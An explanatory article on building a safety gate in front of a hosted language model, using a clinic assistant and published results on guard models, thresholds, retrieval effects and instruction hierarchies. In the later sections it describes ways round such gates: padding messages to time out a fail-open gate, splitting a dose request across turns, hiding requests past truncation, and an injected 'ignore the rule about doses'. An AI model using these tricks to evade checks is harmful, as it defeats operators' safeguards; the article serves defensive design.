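# Calling a hosted language model only after a safety gate

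## How a gated two-model pipeline works and why it is built

A gated language-model pipeline is a chatbot design in which a component called the gate checks each user request against a policy. If the request passes, software forwards it to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. The operator, the organisation that builds the service and offers it to users, controls the gate and the policy. The generator is normally a hosted model, a general-purpose model that another company, the provider, runs on its own servers and sells access to over a network. The operator sends text to the model and receives text back, but never holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces.

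A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text and then trains it further, for instance to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. A classifier takes a text and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "allowed" or "not allowed". A gate is a classifier, and it can be a list of patterns, a small trained model or a large language model instructed to answer only pass or fail. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places input filtering and output moderation at the deployment stage, after training. An operator who cannot retrain any model can therefore still add both.

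### The clinic's assistant

Suppose a clinic puts an assistant on its website. The assistant may give opening hours and general health information, but not a diagnosis or a dose. People who have written such policies for medical systems have drawn the line in different places.

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews a patient and leaves every medical decision to a doctor who reviews the case afterwards. They barred it from giving "individualized medical advice", by which they meant a diagnosis based on the person's own symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation (a drug, a lifestyle change, a test, a referral) tailored to the person's needs. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for patient-facing assistants, has looser criteria. An assistant may give guidance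 about a patient's own medication if it phrases the guidance as education, such as what people on a given drug commonly need to consider, and tells the patient to confirm it with a clinician.

Rules about doses are easier to state precisely. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes four rules that two clinicians settled on for a mental-health chatbot. One forbids a reply that names a medication from giving a dose or instructions for taking it. Another requires a referral to a licensed professional once a case is moderately severe, whereas g-AMIE's policy forbids it from giving a referral tailored to the patient and leaves that to the doctor.

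The clinic therefore has to choose a policy and write it down. For example, it could use Vedadi and colleagues' definition of a diagnosis and the clinicians' rule on doses, and let the assistant suggest seeing a clinician in general terms. *CareGuardAI* (2026) classifies sample replies in a way that fits this policy. Telling someone to take 500 mg of a drug twice daily or that they definitely have diabetes is a violation, while saying that the symptoms could have several causes and need a proper evaluation is safe.

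### One request, from message to log entry

A visitor types, "My son has a fever. What usually helps, and are you open on Saturday?" The message goes to the clinic's own server, where the gate runs before anything else happens.

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, shows what this stage can contain. Hargrove (2026), in *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, announced its official launch in May 2026, after a quiet release in March during which more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions. According to the record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published for the pilot in October 2025, the software first uses simple text patterns to find phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user. The developers' *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes a further check that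 returns pass or fail on whether the message is a jailbreak, an attempt to talk the model out of its rules. A question router also sorts messages into categories such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that government guidance can answer.

The clinic's gate checks whether the visitor is asking for a diagnosis or a dose. This visitor is not, so the message becomes an approved request. If the visitor had asked how much paracetamol to give a child of a certain weight, the gate would have stopped the message, and the software would have returned a fixed text pointing to the clinic's phone line or a pharmacist. The fixed response can vary with the type of message. *ECHO* (2026) describes a health assistant that an operator can run on its own machines. Without running the language model, it shows the patient's emergency contacts when a message matches the crisis patterns and gives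 a short refusal when a message is off-topic.

Operators can set whether the gate finishes before the generator starts, and this setting is easy to get wrong. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* distinguishes blocking checks, which finish before the generator starts, from parallel checks, which run alongside it. A parallel check saves time, but it may waste computation on a request that then fails, and the message may already have left the operator's systems. Only a blocking check is a gate in the sense used here. It also costs less when a request fails. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that when Amazon's filter blocks an input, the customer pays for the check but not for the generator.

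Next the clinic's software assembles the prompt, the full text that the generator will receive. It contains the system prompt, with the operator's standing instructions ("you answer for a clinic; give no diagnosis and no dose"), followed by the visitor's message. It must also contain the opening hours, since a general-purpose model can't reliably supply this clinic's Saturday hours. GOV.UK Chat adds information on a larger scale by searching an index of roughly 100,000 government pages for passages close in meaning to the question. It puts these passages in the prompt, with instructions to answer only from them.

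The software then sends the prompt to the hosted model and waits for the answer. At the time of DSIT's record, GOV.UK Chat used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic developed and Amazon hosts. The *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* states that Anthropic has no access to the questions. Because the company that trained a model and the company that runs it can be different, an operator who wants to know where its users' messages go needs to check both.

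The model's draft recommends rest and fluids, gives the Saturday hours and adds unrequested advice on how many millilitres of children's paracetamol to give and how often. The gate was right to approve the visitor's question, which was within the policy, but the answer breaks the policy. The output check is meant to catch this by comparing the draft with the rules before the visitor reads it. In Amazon's version, the software returns an answer that passes unchanged, and otherwise replaces it with a fixed message or masks the sensitive parts. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models with a component called Guard, which checks messages in both directions between user and model. If a draft fails, Guard can have the model repair it and test the new version, or send a fixed text.

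The visitor gets the reply, and the software writes a log entry. A useful entry holds the message, the gate's verdict, the prompt, the draft and the verdict on the draft. GOV.UK Chat keeps questions, answers and the details of each model response for 12 months. It stores a question only after it passes a pattern-based check for personal data, so the database has no record of questions the check rejected by mistake.

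Such a mistake is a false block, in which the software stops a request or an answer that the policy allows. In a false pass, the software lets through one that breaks the policy. The visitor who asks about Saturday and gets the fixed text about pharmacists has met a false block. If the unrequested dose reaches the screen, the output check has made a false pass. Tightening a check usually reduces false passes but causes more false blocks, and the right balance depends on who is using the service. When the GOV.UK team added its first output check in 2024, it worried most about false blocks, which would make the chatbot less useful, and accepted some false passes because the pilot was closed to the public. A clinic with a website open to the public could hardly accept false passes for that reason.

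### Why operators split the work

The usual reason for renting the generator is quality. The largest hosted models write better than any model a clinic could run on its own computer, and they cope with misspelt, rambling or half-translated questions. This matters very little when the service only gives opening hours, but it may matter a good deal when it explains a fever to a worried parent.

The gate and the output check exist because the provider does not know the clinic's rules. Providers filter against their own broad categories. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, lists the four that customers can adjust on Google's Vertex AI platform: hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material. An accurate dose of children's paracetamol would not normally fall under any of them. GOV.UK Chat also has rules specific to its service. Its output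 check screens for political rhetoric, among other things, and Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* reports that the service must not act as a professional adviser on tax, financial or legal matters. A provider could not impose that rule on all its customers, because some of the thousands of businesses it serves are tax advisers.

A separate gate also leaves a record of its verdicts as labels, which the operator can compare with the right answers. The GOV.UK team keeps sets of questions paired with their correct category for this purpose. A refusal within a paragraph of generated prose is much harder to count. Because the parts are separate, the operator can also swap them. The team's 2024 output check ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and by October 2025 the service ran on Claude.

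"Two-model" refers to the roles, which a single model can fill. In DSIT's record, the same Claude model sorts the questions, writes the answers and checks them, in separate calls with separate instructions. This is simple to run, but it probably weakens the case for several checks, because a model that misreads a phrasing in one role may misread it in the others.

### What the operator could do instead

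The clinic could publish prewritten answers instead of using a generator. Software that picks from a list cannot produce a dose that nobody put on the list, and it is the better tool for questions about opening hours. It fails on questions that no one foresaw. DSIT names ordinary search and navigation as the alternatives to GOV.UK Chat, but objects that neither lets people explore the material through a conversation. In practice, the two approaches are usually combined. The fixed texts that a gate returns are prewritten answers, and a clinic could also use one to answer every question about hours.

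A clinic can instead run a single model on its own machines. Patients' messages then stay in the building, and no outside company can suddenly change the model. However, the clinic has to buy and maintain the hardware, and the model will probably write less well. Running the model locally also doesn't replace the safety gate. ECHO, which was built for local use, still puts three pattern checks and a trained classifier in front of its language model.

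An operator can add "never give a dose" to a hosted model's system prompt in a minute, but two teams have judged such instructions insufficient on their own. The GOV.UK team tried relying on them, and *Output guardrails* (2024) reports that testers playing attackers exposed problems the team did not believe it could fix by rewording the prompt. The team published no figures to support that judgment, and the models it used are now old. Vedadi and colleagues called instruction-following alone "an insufficient safeguard" for g-AMIE. Their reason applies even without attackers, because worried patients press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give one.

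The g-AMIE trial, in which actors played patients in 60 scenarios, gives some idea of how hard it is to avoid giving individualised advice. With both a prompt and a separate checker, g-AMIE avoided it in 90.0% of consultations. With only the instruction, nurse practitioners and physician assistants avoided it in 91.7%, and early-career doctors in 71.7%. Because g-AMIE's figure covers the prompt and checker together, it doesn't show how well the prompt would have worked alone. The doctors' figure suggests that an instruction not to advise is a weak barrier when someone is asking for advice, even for people who fully understand the instruction.

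### Safety and the context of use

A more general argument supports putting checks outside the model. In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property* that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without saying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing. An email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment is ordinary in itself. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, including legitimate marketing. A model that has to judge without the context will therefore refuse some harmless requests and fulfil some harmful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the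 point where the attacker uses the output, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

They make exceptions to the claim. Some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they want the model to refuse to produce it. They also say that reliance on flawed medical advice is outside their subject, and grant that studying models makes sense for that problem. This matters for the clinic, where the person most likely to be harmed is an honest visitor who believes a wrong answer. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects that the thesis is too broad: some safety measures work best inside the model and others around it, so a blanket rule against either is no help. Cullen seems to be right about the clinic, because the generator's ability to recognise that a certain rash with a fever is urgent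 depends on its training, and no gate can supply that knowledge.

A gate sits outside the model, where Narayanan and Kapoor want the defences, but it still lacks context about the visitor. Its policy encodes the fact that the website belongs to a clinic, but its only information about the visitor is the message or, at best, the conversation so far. A question about the highest safe dose of a painkiller reads the same whether it comes from a nursing student, a parent or someone thinking of an overdose. ECHO's crisis pattern matches only when a drug's name and a word for self-harm appear close together. Its second-stage classifier is meant to catch dangerous questions without explicit language, but it also has only the text.

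The clinic's flat ban on doses is sensible because the model can't tell who is asking, and the ban makes the visitor's identity irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a similar trade-off in a note on intimate images. A model can't tell whether the person shown has consented, yet many developers accept a refusal of all nudity because that loss is tolerable, whereas refusing all emails would not be. Refusing to give doses does little harm when visitors can read the leaflet in the box or ask a nearby pharmacist. The ban deliberately leaves even a nursing student's fair question unanswered. Refusing all general health information, however, would leave the assistant with nothing useful to do.

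The log lets an operator recover a little of the context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it is far easier to judge an account with hundreds of queries than each query as it arrives. This helps an operator whose users sign in, but a clinic with anonymous visitors will mostly have single conversations to review.

The gate also cannot check the answer, because the generator has not written it yet. Shortly after GOV.UK Chat's launch, the tax expert Dan Neidle asked it whether a £1,000 rise on a salary of £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reported that the chatbot told him he would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit, omitting the £100,000 threshold at which people lose eligibility. His question was about a published rule, which is what the service is for. A gate strict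 enough to block it because it mentioned his own salary would also have blocked a large share of the parents asking about childcare.

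## The gate that decides which requests reach the model

Gates differ in what they compare a request with. The simplest gates use a table of permissions. Others use a model, which compares the request with harm categories it learned in training or with the operator's policy, which the software sends to the model with every message. A service can run several gates in a row, and the ones that cost least to run normally go first.

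### Rules on who is asking and for what

A fixed-rule gate checks whether its rules permit a given combination of facts that the software already holds, without interpreting the message. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a design proposal from the company SuperAgentX AI, describes a request by four fields: the principal (the person or program asking), the action, the resource that the action touches, and the context. Under role-based access control, the decision depends on the person's role, so a nurse may open a patient's record but a receptionist may not. Attribute-based access control adds other properties, such as the time of day. The gate outputs a decision to allow or deny the request. In UPA, the decision can also carry obligations, such as getting a human's approval first or writing an audit record.

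With such rules, the clinic could restrict a dosing tool to its own signed-in pharmacists. The rules give the same verdict every time, and staff can read them to see why. But an anonymous visitor to a public website has no role to look up. Asking for the visitor's purpose doesn't help much either, because someone who picks "general health" from a menu can still type a question about doses.

Word patterns are the only fixed rules that use the request's text, and they fail when permitted and forbidden requests share a vocabulary. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, gives a policy that forbids asking for session cookies or session temporary files. One compliant request is to store working files that "should be temporary and deleted after two days". A pattern that blocks "temporary" near "files" would stop this request and miss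 a forbidden one that describes the cookies without naming them.

### Guard models with fixed categories

A guard model is a language model trained or instructed to judge whether a text breaks a policy. The most common kind is trained on a fixed set of categories. It takes a message and returns a label, often with a category and a score. Meta's Llama Guard series works this way. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a smaller guard model that handles only requests and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, the most likely category and a confidence value.

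HaloGuard's developers began with written rules covering 46 areas, 29 of them harmful and 17 harmless. They divided these areas into 2,940 subcategories and used other language models to generate example messages for each. For every harmful subcategory, they also generated a harmless counterpart on the same topic, with similar words but a different intent. A request for help in releasing chlorine gas might be paired with a question about the law on chemical weapons. Without such pairs, a model can learn to treat the word "chlorine" as a sign of harm, and it will then block historians, lawyers and safety officers.

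A fixed-category guard cannot apply a rule that its developer never put into the training data. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a health start-up that wants to allow general wellness explanations but refuse diagnoses and prescriptions. A guard trained to refuse serious medical questions would block the explanations too, and changing that would mean collecting new examples and retraining. The clinic might well have the opposite problem, because a guard with ordinary harm categories, like the provider's own filters, would probably let through a question about a child's dose. The clinic could still use such a guard as a first filter against violent or criminal requests, but it would need something else to enforce its own two rules.

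### Models that take the written policy as input

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for this purpose. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the developer supplies a policy along with each message, and the model reasons from the policy and returns a label with its reasoning. Anyone can download the weights, so the clinic could run this step on its own machine even though the model that writes the replies is hosted elsewhere. TechInformed reports that the smaller version fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. If the clinic later decides that its assistant may repeat the dose printed on the box, it can edit a sentence in the policy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that such a change takes hours rather than weeks.

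A flexible gate can still give wrong verdicts. OpenAI's main test in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the labels for all of them matched. According to Maginative, the larger version got 46.3% right, against 43.2% for GPT-5. This strict measure doesn't show how often a gate built on the model would wrongly pass or block a request. According to TechInformed, OpenAI also concedes that classifiers trained on large labelled collections can still do better on some complex risks, and that the model may take too much computing time to run on every message.

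Suleymanov and colleagues compared the smaller version with other guards on eight sets of model answers (not requests). It averaged 82% accuracy, ahead of Llama Guard 4 at 77% but behind WildGuard, a fixed-category guard, at 86%. The ordinary gpt-oss-20B, with a plain instruction to act as a judge, reached 83%. On general harms, the ability to follow a supplied policy therefore gave no advantage. It should help with rules that no guard's developer anticipated, and the same team has a small piece of evidence for that. In their own system, two copies of a model argue for and against a violation, using passages from the policy, and a third decides. When the team replaced the safety policy with one on Wikipedia vandalism, the system classified 100 edits, half of them vandalism, with 90% accuracy.

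A policy-reading gate also has no rule to apply to requests the policy doesn't cover. If the clinic's policy forbids "giving a dose" but doesn't mention questions about whether a dose already taken was too high, the gate may allow one phrasing of such a question and block another.

### Refuse, advise or reframe

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, write the usual arrangement as a formula. Let *x* be the request, *g* the gate, *f* the generator and *y* the reply that the user receives. The gate assigns *x* a label, which is either Safe or one of several kinds of risk. Then:

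*y* = *f*(*x*) if *g*(*x*) = Safe  
*y* = Reject(*g*(*x*)) otherwise

Reject stands for the fixed refusal. Huang and colleagues refer to calling the model only after a safety gate as hard gating. They object that the gate and the generator often follow different standards, so a cautious gate will refuse requests that the generator's rules allow and that the generator would have handled well.

In their alternative, the guard returns a label *c* and a short explanation *e*, and the software puts both in front of the request:

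*x′* = [Risk = *c*; Explanation = *e*] followed by *x*  
*y* = *f*(*x′*)

The generator now answers every request. If the guard has no warning to add, the request goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the generator receives both the request and the warning. A parent who asks how much paracetamol to give a small child might get sensible advice about fever and a suggestion to ask a pharmacist, whereas a hard gate would have returned only the fixed text.

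The measured gains are limited. Researchers trained a guard called GuardAdvisor and compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without its advice. On questions with typing errors and similar noise, the answers with advice won 63.11% of the comparisons and the originals won 34.29%. On questions that test honesty about a model's limits, such as a request for live weather, the answers with advice won 68.79% and the originals 28.03%. These gains depend on the quality of the advice. When GPT-4o supplied the advice for the noisy questions, the answers with advice won 39.48% of the comparisons and the originals won 59.08%. The guard added a modest delay of 2% to 10%, depending on how many requests were harmful.

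None of these comparisons involves a harmful request. The paper claims that advice reduces needless refusals and keeps the system safe, but its main text supports this with only two worked examples and no rates. The formulas imply that, given the same labels, the advisory scheme sends every request to the generator, including those a hard gate would stop. The scheme therefore loses the guarantee that a flagged harmful request never reaches the generator, but it allows a useful answer when a harmless request is flagged by mistake. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well the generator follows the warning.

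*SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) uses a classifier to assign each request to one or more of 45 categories, each with one of three actions attached. "Block" calls for a refusal, "reframe" turns the request towards something harmless, such as explaining why harassment does damage, and "forward" lets the request proceed. When several categories apply, the most restrictive action wins. The system then joins guidance on what to do and avoid, the action, and the original request, and sends the combined text to the model. This happens even when the action is "block", so a refusal depends on the model following the instruction.

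The team tested SHIELD on five models that accept both images and text, using 100 attacks from each of five collections. They report that it lowers jailbreak rates throughout, but their table shows mixed results. The share of attacks that obtained a harmful answer fell from 71% to 52% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 68% to 56% for LLaVA-1.5, two models whose developers had given them no explicit safety training. It rose from 57% to 60% for Qwen2 and from 6% to 12% for Llama 3.2, whose share of useless, off-topic replies fell from 73% to 36%. On one collection of attacks, which hides the harmful text inside an image, Qwen2's rate rose from 66% to 86%. These rates don't distinguish between cases where the classifier chose the wrong category and cases where the model ignored the right instruction.

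An operator can keep the three outcomes and avoid this weakness by enforcing "block" in code, so that a blocked request is never sent to the model. The clinic might block questions about doses and reframe a request for a diagnosis as a request for general information about the symptoms.

### The threshold

Many guards compute a score before they return a label. The software compares the score with a threshold and blocks the request if the score is higher. Lowering the threshold lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better classifier or a clearer policy.

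Suppose the score is a calibrated probability *p* that the message breaks the policy. Let *a* be the harm of passing a message that breaks the policy and *b* the harm of blocking one that doesn't, measured in the same unit. The expected harm is *p* × *a* if the gate passes the message and (1 − *p*) × *b* if it blocks it, so blocking does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *b* / (*a* + *b*). If the clinic considers a leaked dose nine times as bad as a needless refusal, it should block at any score above 0.1. This threshold depends on the score being calibrated, so the clinic has to check on its own messages that about one in ten of those scoring near 0.1 really break the policy.

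Different harms justify different thresholds. *HaloGuard 1.0* sets one for each label, so that the gate catches more in high-risk categories and blocks less in categories with many legitimate questions. Training also affects the balance between catching harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. After a first round of training on labelled examples, GuardAdvisor recognised 97.78% of harmful requests but only 68.99% of harmless ones. Huang and colleagues then continued training with a wider and better balanced mix of data, after which it recognised 85.95% of harmful requests and 95.08% of harmless ones. Used as a hard gate, it would then block about 5% of harmless requests instead of 31%, but miss about 14% of harmful ones instead of 2%.

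A model that returns only "pass" or "fail" gives no score to compare with a threshold. The operator can then adjust how strict the gate is only by rewording the model's instruction, which is much less precise than changing a threshold.

### Two sets of measurements from 2026

The HaloGuard report covers tests on seven public collections of prompts: OpenAI Moderation, two versions of Aegis, ToxicChat, SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and WildGuardTest. The smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, blocked 4.3% of harmless prompts and let through 9.5% of harmful ones. Its average F1 was 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen, which is about nine times as large. F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only if a guard catches most harmful prompts and most of the prompts it flags are harmful. Results for HaloGuard's larger model, with 4 billion parameters, are harder to use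 because one table in the report gives 4.7% false blocks and 7.7% false passes, while another gives 3.5% and 9.6%.

If the clinic received 1,000 messages a day, 50 of which broke its policy, a gate with the smaller model's error rates would let through about 5 of those 50. It would also block about 41 of the 950 permitted messages, so nearly half of the messages it blocked would be permitted ones.

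Performance may well be worse in practice, because the company measured its own product and trained it partly on material from Aegis, ToxicChat and WildGuard, which also supply four of the seven test collections. The report argues instead that the true error rate is lower. Its team reviewed 1,420 failures and decided that 77% of the apparent false passes were errors in the test labels, which would lower the rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some of the examples are convincing, such as "Tell me a joke about men", which one collection marks as harmful. But the reviewers judged each case by the company's own rules, the same rules it had used to train the model. The review mainly shows that an error rate means little without a set policy, and the clinic's policy differs from all of these.

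Language makes a much larger difference. In the company's multilingual test, the smaller model blocked 16.2% of harmless prompts in European languages and Hebrew, 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% in Indian languages and Nepali. The rate for English in the same test was 22.1%, according to the table, but the text compares the other languages with the 4.3% from the public collections. The larger model still blocked 60.7% of harmless prompts in the Indian group. At that rate, a clinic would block most harmless messages from patients who write in Bengali. The developers attribute the problem to limited training data in these languages, which seems plausible because a model five times the size hardly helped.

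Cisneros-Velarde's benchmark is closer to the clinic's problem because it tests an organisation's own rules. It has nine policies for a technology company, on matters such as private data and malicious scripts, and 25 requests for each policy, 225 in all. About half of the requests comply, and Cisneros-Velarde deliberately made these difficult by using words or meanings close to what the policy forbids. He assumes that the organisation runs a modest model on its own machines as the gate and rents a stronger one from a provider, so the gate can stop a request containing a trade secret before it reaches the provider.

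Cisneros-Velarde tested six open models, none of them a specialist guard, with 13 ways of putting the question. The best result, 55.11%, came from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with all nine policies in a single prompt. That figure counts a blocked request as correct only if the model also named the right policy. A gate only needs to decide whether to pass or block a request, and the same run got that right 72% of the time. The counts below, derived from his reported percentages, show that most of its errors were false blocks.

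| Model and method | Violations let through (of 105) | Permitted requests blocked (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, all policies in one prompt | 8 | 55 |
| Mistral 7B, all policies in one prompt | 13 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one question per policy | 0 | 120 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one question per policy, reworded | 73 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 1B, arguments for and against, reworded | 99 | 2 |

The two Llama rows use the same model. In the first, the software prompted the model to check whether the request complied with each policy in turn, and the model blocked everything. In the second, it prompted the model to check whether a list of steps for carrying out the request was associated with the forbidden action, and the model let through 70% of the violations. Operators would not guess such a large difference from reading the two prompts, so anyone who builds a gate from a general model has to test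 the exact wording, and test it again after every change.

Headline accuracy can be misleading, as the last row shows. Gemma 3 1B scored 53.33%, joint second in the study, because it approved nearly every request and slightly more than half of the test requests were permitted. It would be close to useless as a gate, although the paper cites its score as a reason to consider very small models. Mistral 7B is a better argument for a small model because, when judged only on whether to pass or block a request, it was right slightly more often than gpt-oss-120B. It still blocked 38% of the permitted requests. That rate should be lower in ordinary traffic, which would contain fewer trick cases, but the benchmark results can't be used to estimate how much lower.

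### Retrieved documents change the verdict

Many services, including GOV.UK Chat, search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the gate runs after that step and receives the whole prompt, its verdict on the same user request can change. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happened with five guards, which were three versions of Llama Guard and the two gpt-oss models. Each guard checked 6,795 harmful requests twice, once alone and once with five related passages from Wikipedia.

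On average, the verdict flipped in 10.9% of cases, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the guard. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. In 72% of the flips, a correct verdict became a wrong one, so the guard approved a harmful request that it had just stopped. When the guards were tested on model answers, 8.4% of verdicts flipped.

The passages were harmless, and adding just one caused most of the effect. Random passages also flipped verdicts, though fewer of them for most guards. With 1,569 harmless requests, about 14% of verdicts flipped, but only a third of those flips were for the worse. Ordinary encyclopedia text seems to push a guard towards "safe" whatever the request is, which helps harmless requests that sound alarming get through, but also dangerous ones.

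She and her colleagues tried two remedies. A higher reasoning setting on gpt-oss-120B cut its flip rate on requests by about half a percentage point. Explicitly instructing the guards to ignore the documents reduced flips for three of the five, but raised the share of flips that went the wrong way for four of the five.

The gate should run on the user's message before the search, so that retrieved documents can't interfere with its verdict. A retrieved document may still contain harmful text or hidden instructions, so the software should check documents separately, ideally when somebody adds them to the collection.

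### When no verdict arrives

In She and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20B at the high reasoning setting reached its output limit before giving a verdict in around 20% of cases. A network fault, an overloaded server or a reply in an unexpected format can also leave a request without a label. A fail-open gate then lets the request through, while a fail-closed gate refuses it.

Often nobody makes this choice deliberately. The gate in the formula above fails closed, because the generator answers only if the label is Safe, so a missing label blocks the request. But a programmer can just as easily write the test to refuse if the label is Unsafe and answer otherwise. The two versions behave identically as long as the guard returns one of its two labels. If it returns nothing, or "unsafe." with a full stop that the comparison doesn't expect, the second version sends the request to the generator. The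 same happens after a timeout if the code catches the error, logs it and carries on.

A gate that fails open passes every request that gets no verdict, which raises its rate of false passes. Let *m* be the rate when the gate does return a verdict and *u* the share of requests that get none. If missing verdicts are equally common among harmful requests, the overall rate is *u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*. A gate that misses 5% of violations and gives no verdict on 20% of them therefore lets through 24%. The assumption of equal frequency is generous, because someone who discovers that very long messages time out can pad a forbidden request until it times out too.

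If the gate fails closed, its outages become outages of the whole service. The clinic can tolerate this because a page with its phone number and opening hours covers most of what people want. A company that uses a model to summarise its own meeting notes might reasonably choose to fail open. Failing closed also makes the fault visible, because users complain within the hour when every question is refused. A gate that fails open can be broken for weeks while the answers look normal. Either way, the log should record "no verdict" as a separate outcome, and the visitor should see a message about a technical problem, not about the policy.

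### Requests that go round the gate

A gate works only if every request passes through it, and services tend to add new routes to the model. Suppose a clinic's service starts with one text box, whose code calls the gate and then the model. Later someone adds a button to regenerate an answer, a way to edit an earlier message, a phone line that turns speech into text, and a test page for staff. Each has its own code for calling the model. If any of that code skips the gate, no error appears, and tests of the original text box won't catch the omission.

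Raghav and colleagues observe that organisations often build such controls separately into each application, which duplicates the logic and makes enforcement inconsistent. They propose a single component that makes the decisions for every application. In a clinic, the same idea means that only one piece of code holds the key to the provider's service. That code sends a text only if the gate has returned a pass verdict for that exact text, so a programmer who forgets the gate gets an error instead of an answer. Tying the verdict to the exact text also catches a subtler mistake, in which a later step expands or translates a message after the gate has approved it.

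### Less text for the gate than for the generator

A hosted model usually receives the whole conversation with every call so that it can interpret references to earlier messages. Programmers often send the gate only the newest message, which is quicker and cheaper. Suppose a visitor first writes that her daughter weighs 14 kilos and has a fever, then that she has a bottle of children's paracetamol, and finally, "So how much would that be?" The first two messages contain no forbidden request, and the third doesn't mention a drug, a child or a dose. A gate that checks each message separately can approve all three, and the model, which receives the full conversation, then has enough information to calculate a dose.

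Length can create the same mismatch within a single message. HaloGuard was trained on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). If the software cuts a longer message to fit, an attacker can put harmless filler at the start and the real request after the cut. *HaloGuard 1.0* recommends overlapping windows instead. The guard checks each window separately and treats the whole message as unsafe if any window is unsafe. With windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048, an input of 10,000 tokens takes about four checks. Because of the delay, the developers intend this method mainly for reviewing traffic afterwards, when it would be too late to stop the answer.

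Each extra window also adds a chance of a false block. If each window had a 4.3% chance of wrongly flagging harmless text, and the errors were independent, four windows would block about 16% of harmless long messages. Overlapping windows share text, so the real figure should be lower, but it will still exceed 4.3%.

Sending the gate the full conversation closes the gap, but it takes more computation and may make the verdicts less stable. She and colleagues tested documents rather than chat history, but their results give some reason to fear that a long, friendly conversation would also make a guard more likely to return "safe". One sensible compromise is to run the gate twice, on the newest message alone and on the last several turns together, and to block the request if either check fails. The clinic would then refuse a few more harmless visitors, but it would catch the mother's third message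 if the guard can connect it with the other two.

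## The system prompt sent with an approved request

The clinic may well write "give no dose" in both the gate's policy and the system prompt sent with an approved request. If the gate returns "fail", code stops the message. The system prompt, however, is only text that the generator reads. No code checks the answer against it, so whether the generator obeys depends on how the provider trained the model.

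### A ranking that the model learns

A chat model reads a whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. Software puts special tokens around each message to mark its source, such as the operator or the user. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI encodes its levels of authority this way. The tokens only label messages, so the developer has to train the model to prioritize them by rank. During training, the developer shows the model many conversations in which messages of different rank conflict, and rewards answers that follow the higher-ranked one. OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace described this method in 2024 and called the ranking an instruction hierarchy.

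*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states the rule for any number of levels, numbered from *L*₀ at the top. For two levels *L*ᵢ and *L*ⱼ, where *i* < *j*:

- if the instruction at *L*ⱼ conflicts with the one at *L*ᵢ, the model follows *L*ᵢ;
- if the two are compatible, the model follows both.

The paper uses five levels, from highest to lowest: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for an individual user, the user's message, and data and tool outputs. The model has to learn which level takes priority in each of the ten possible pairs. A leaflet that the clinic's software retrieves and adds to the prompt belongs to the lowest level, so an instruction hidden in it should never override the clinic's instructions.

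A text's rank depends on where it appears, so the operator's software should put the visitor's words only in the user's message. If a programmer personalises the system prompt by pasting in the visitor's description of the problem, everything in that description gets the clinic's rank, including an instruction such as "ignore the rule about doses".

### What the provider lets an operator instruct

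OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, has five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. An operator's system prompt counts as a developer instruction, not a system one. The root and system levels contain OpenAI's own hard rules. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that neither developers nor users can override these rules, most of which are prohibitions. The model should therefore refuse to help a user make a bomb, whatever the system prompt contains. Most of the Spec's other rules are defaults, which developers or users can change. By default, for example, the model should not be abusive, but it should generally comply if a user asks for a comic roasting.

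In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the model should obey developers and users except in specific categories that require a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as is safe. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, lists a version dated 18 December 2025 that keeps the order of root, system, developer and user.

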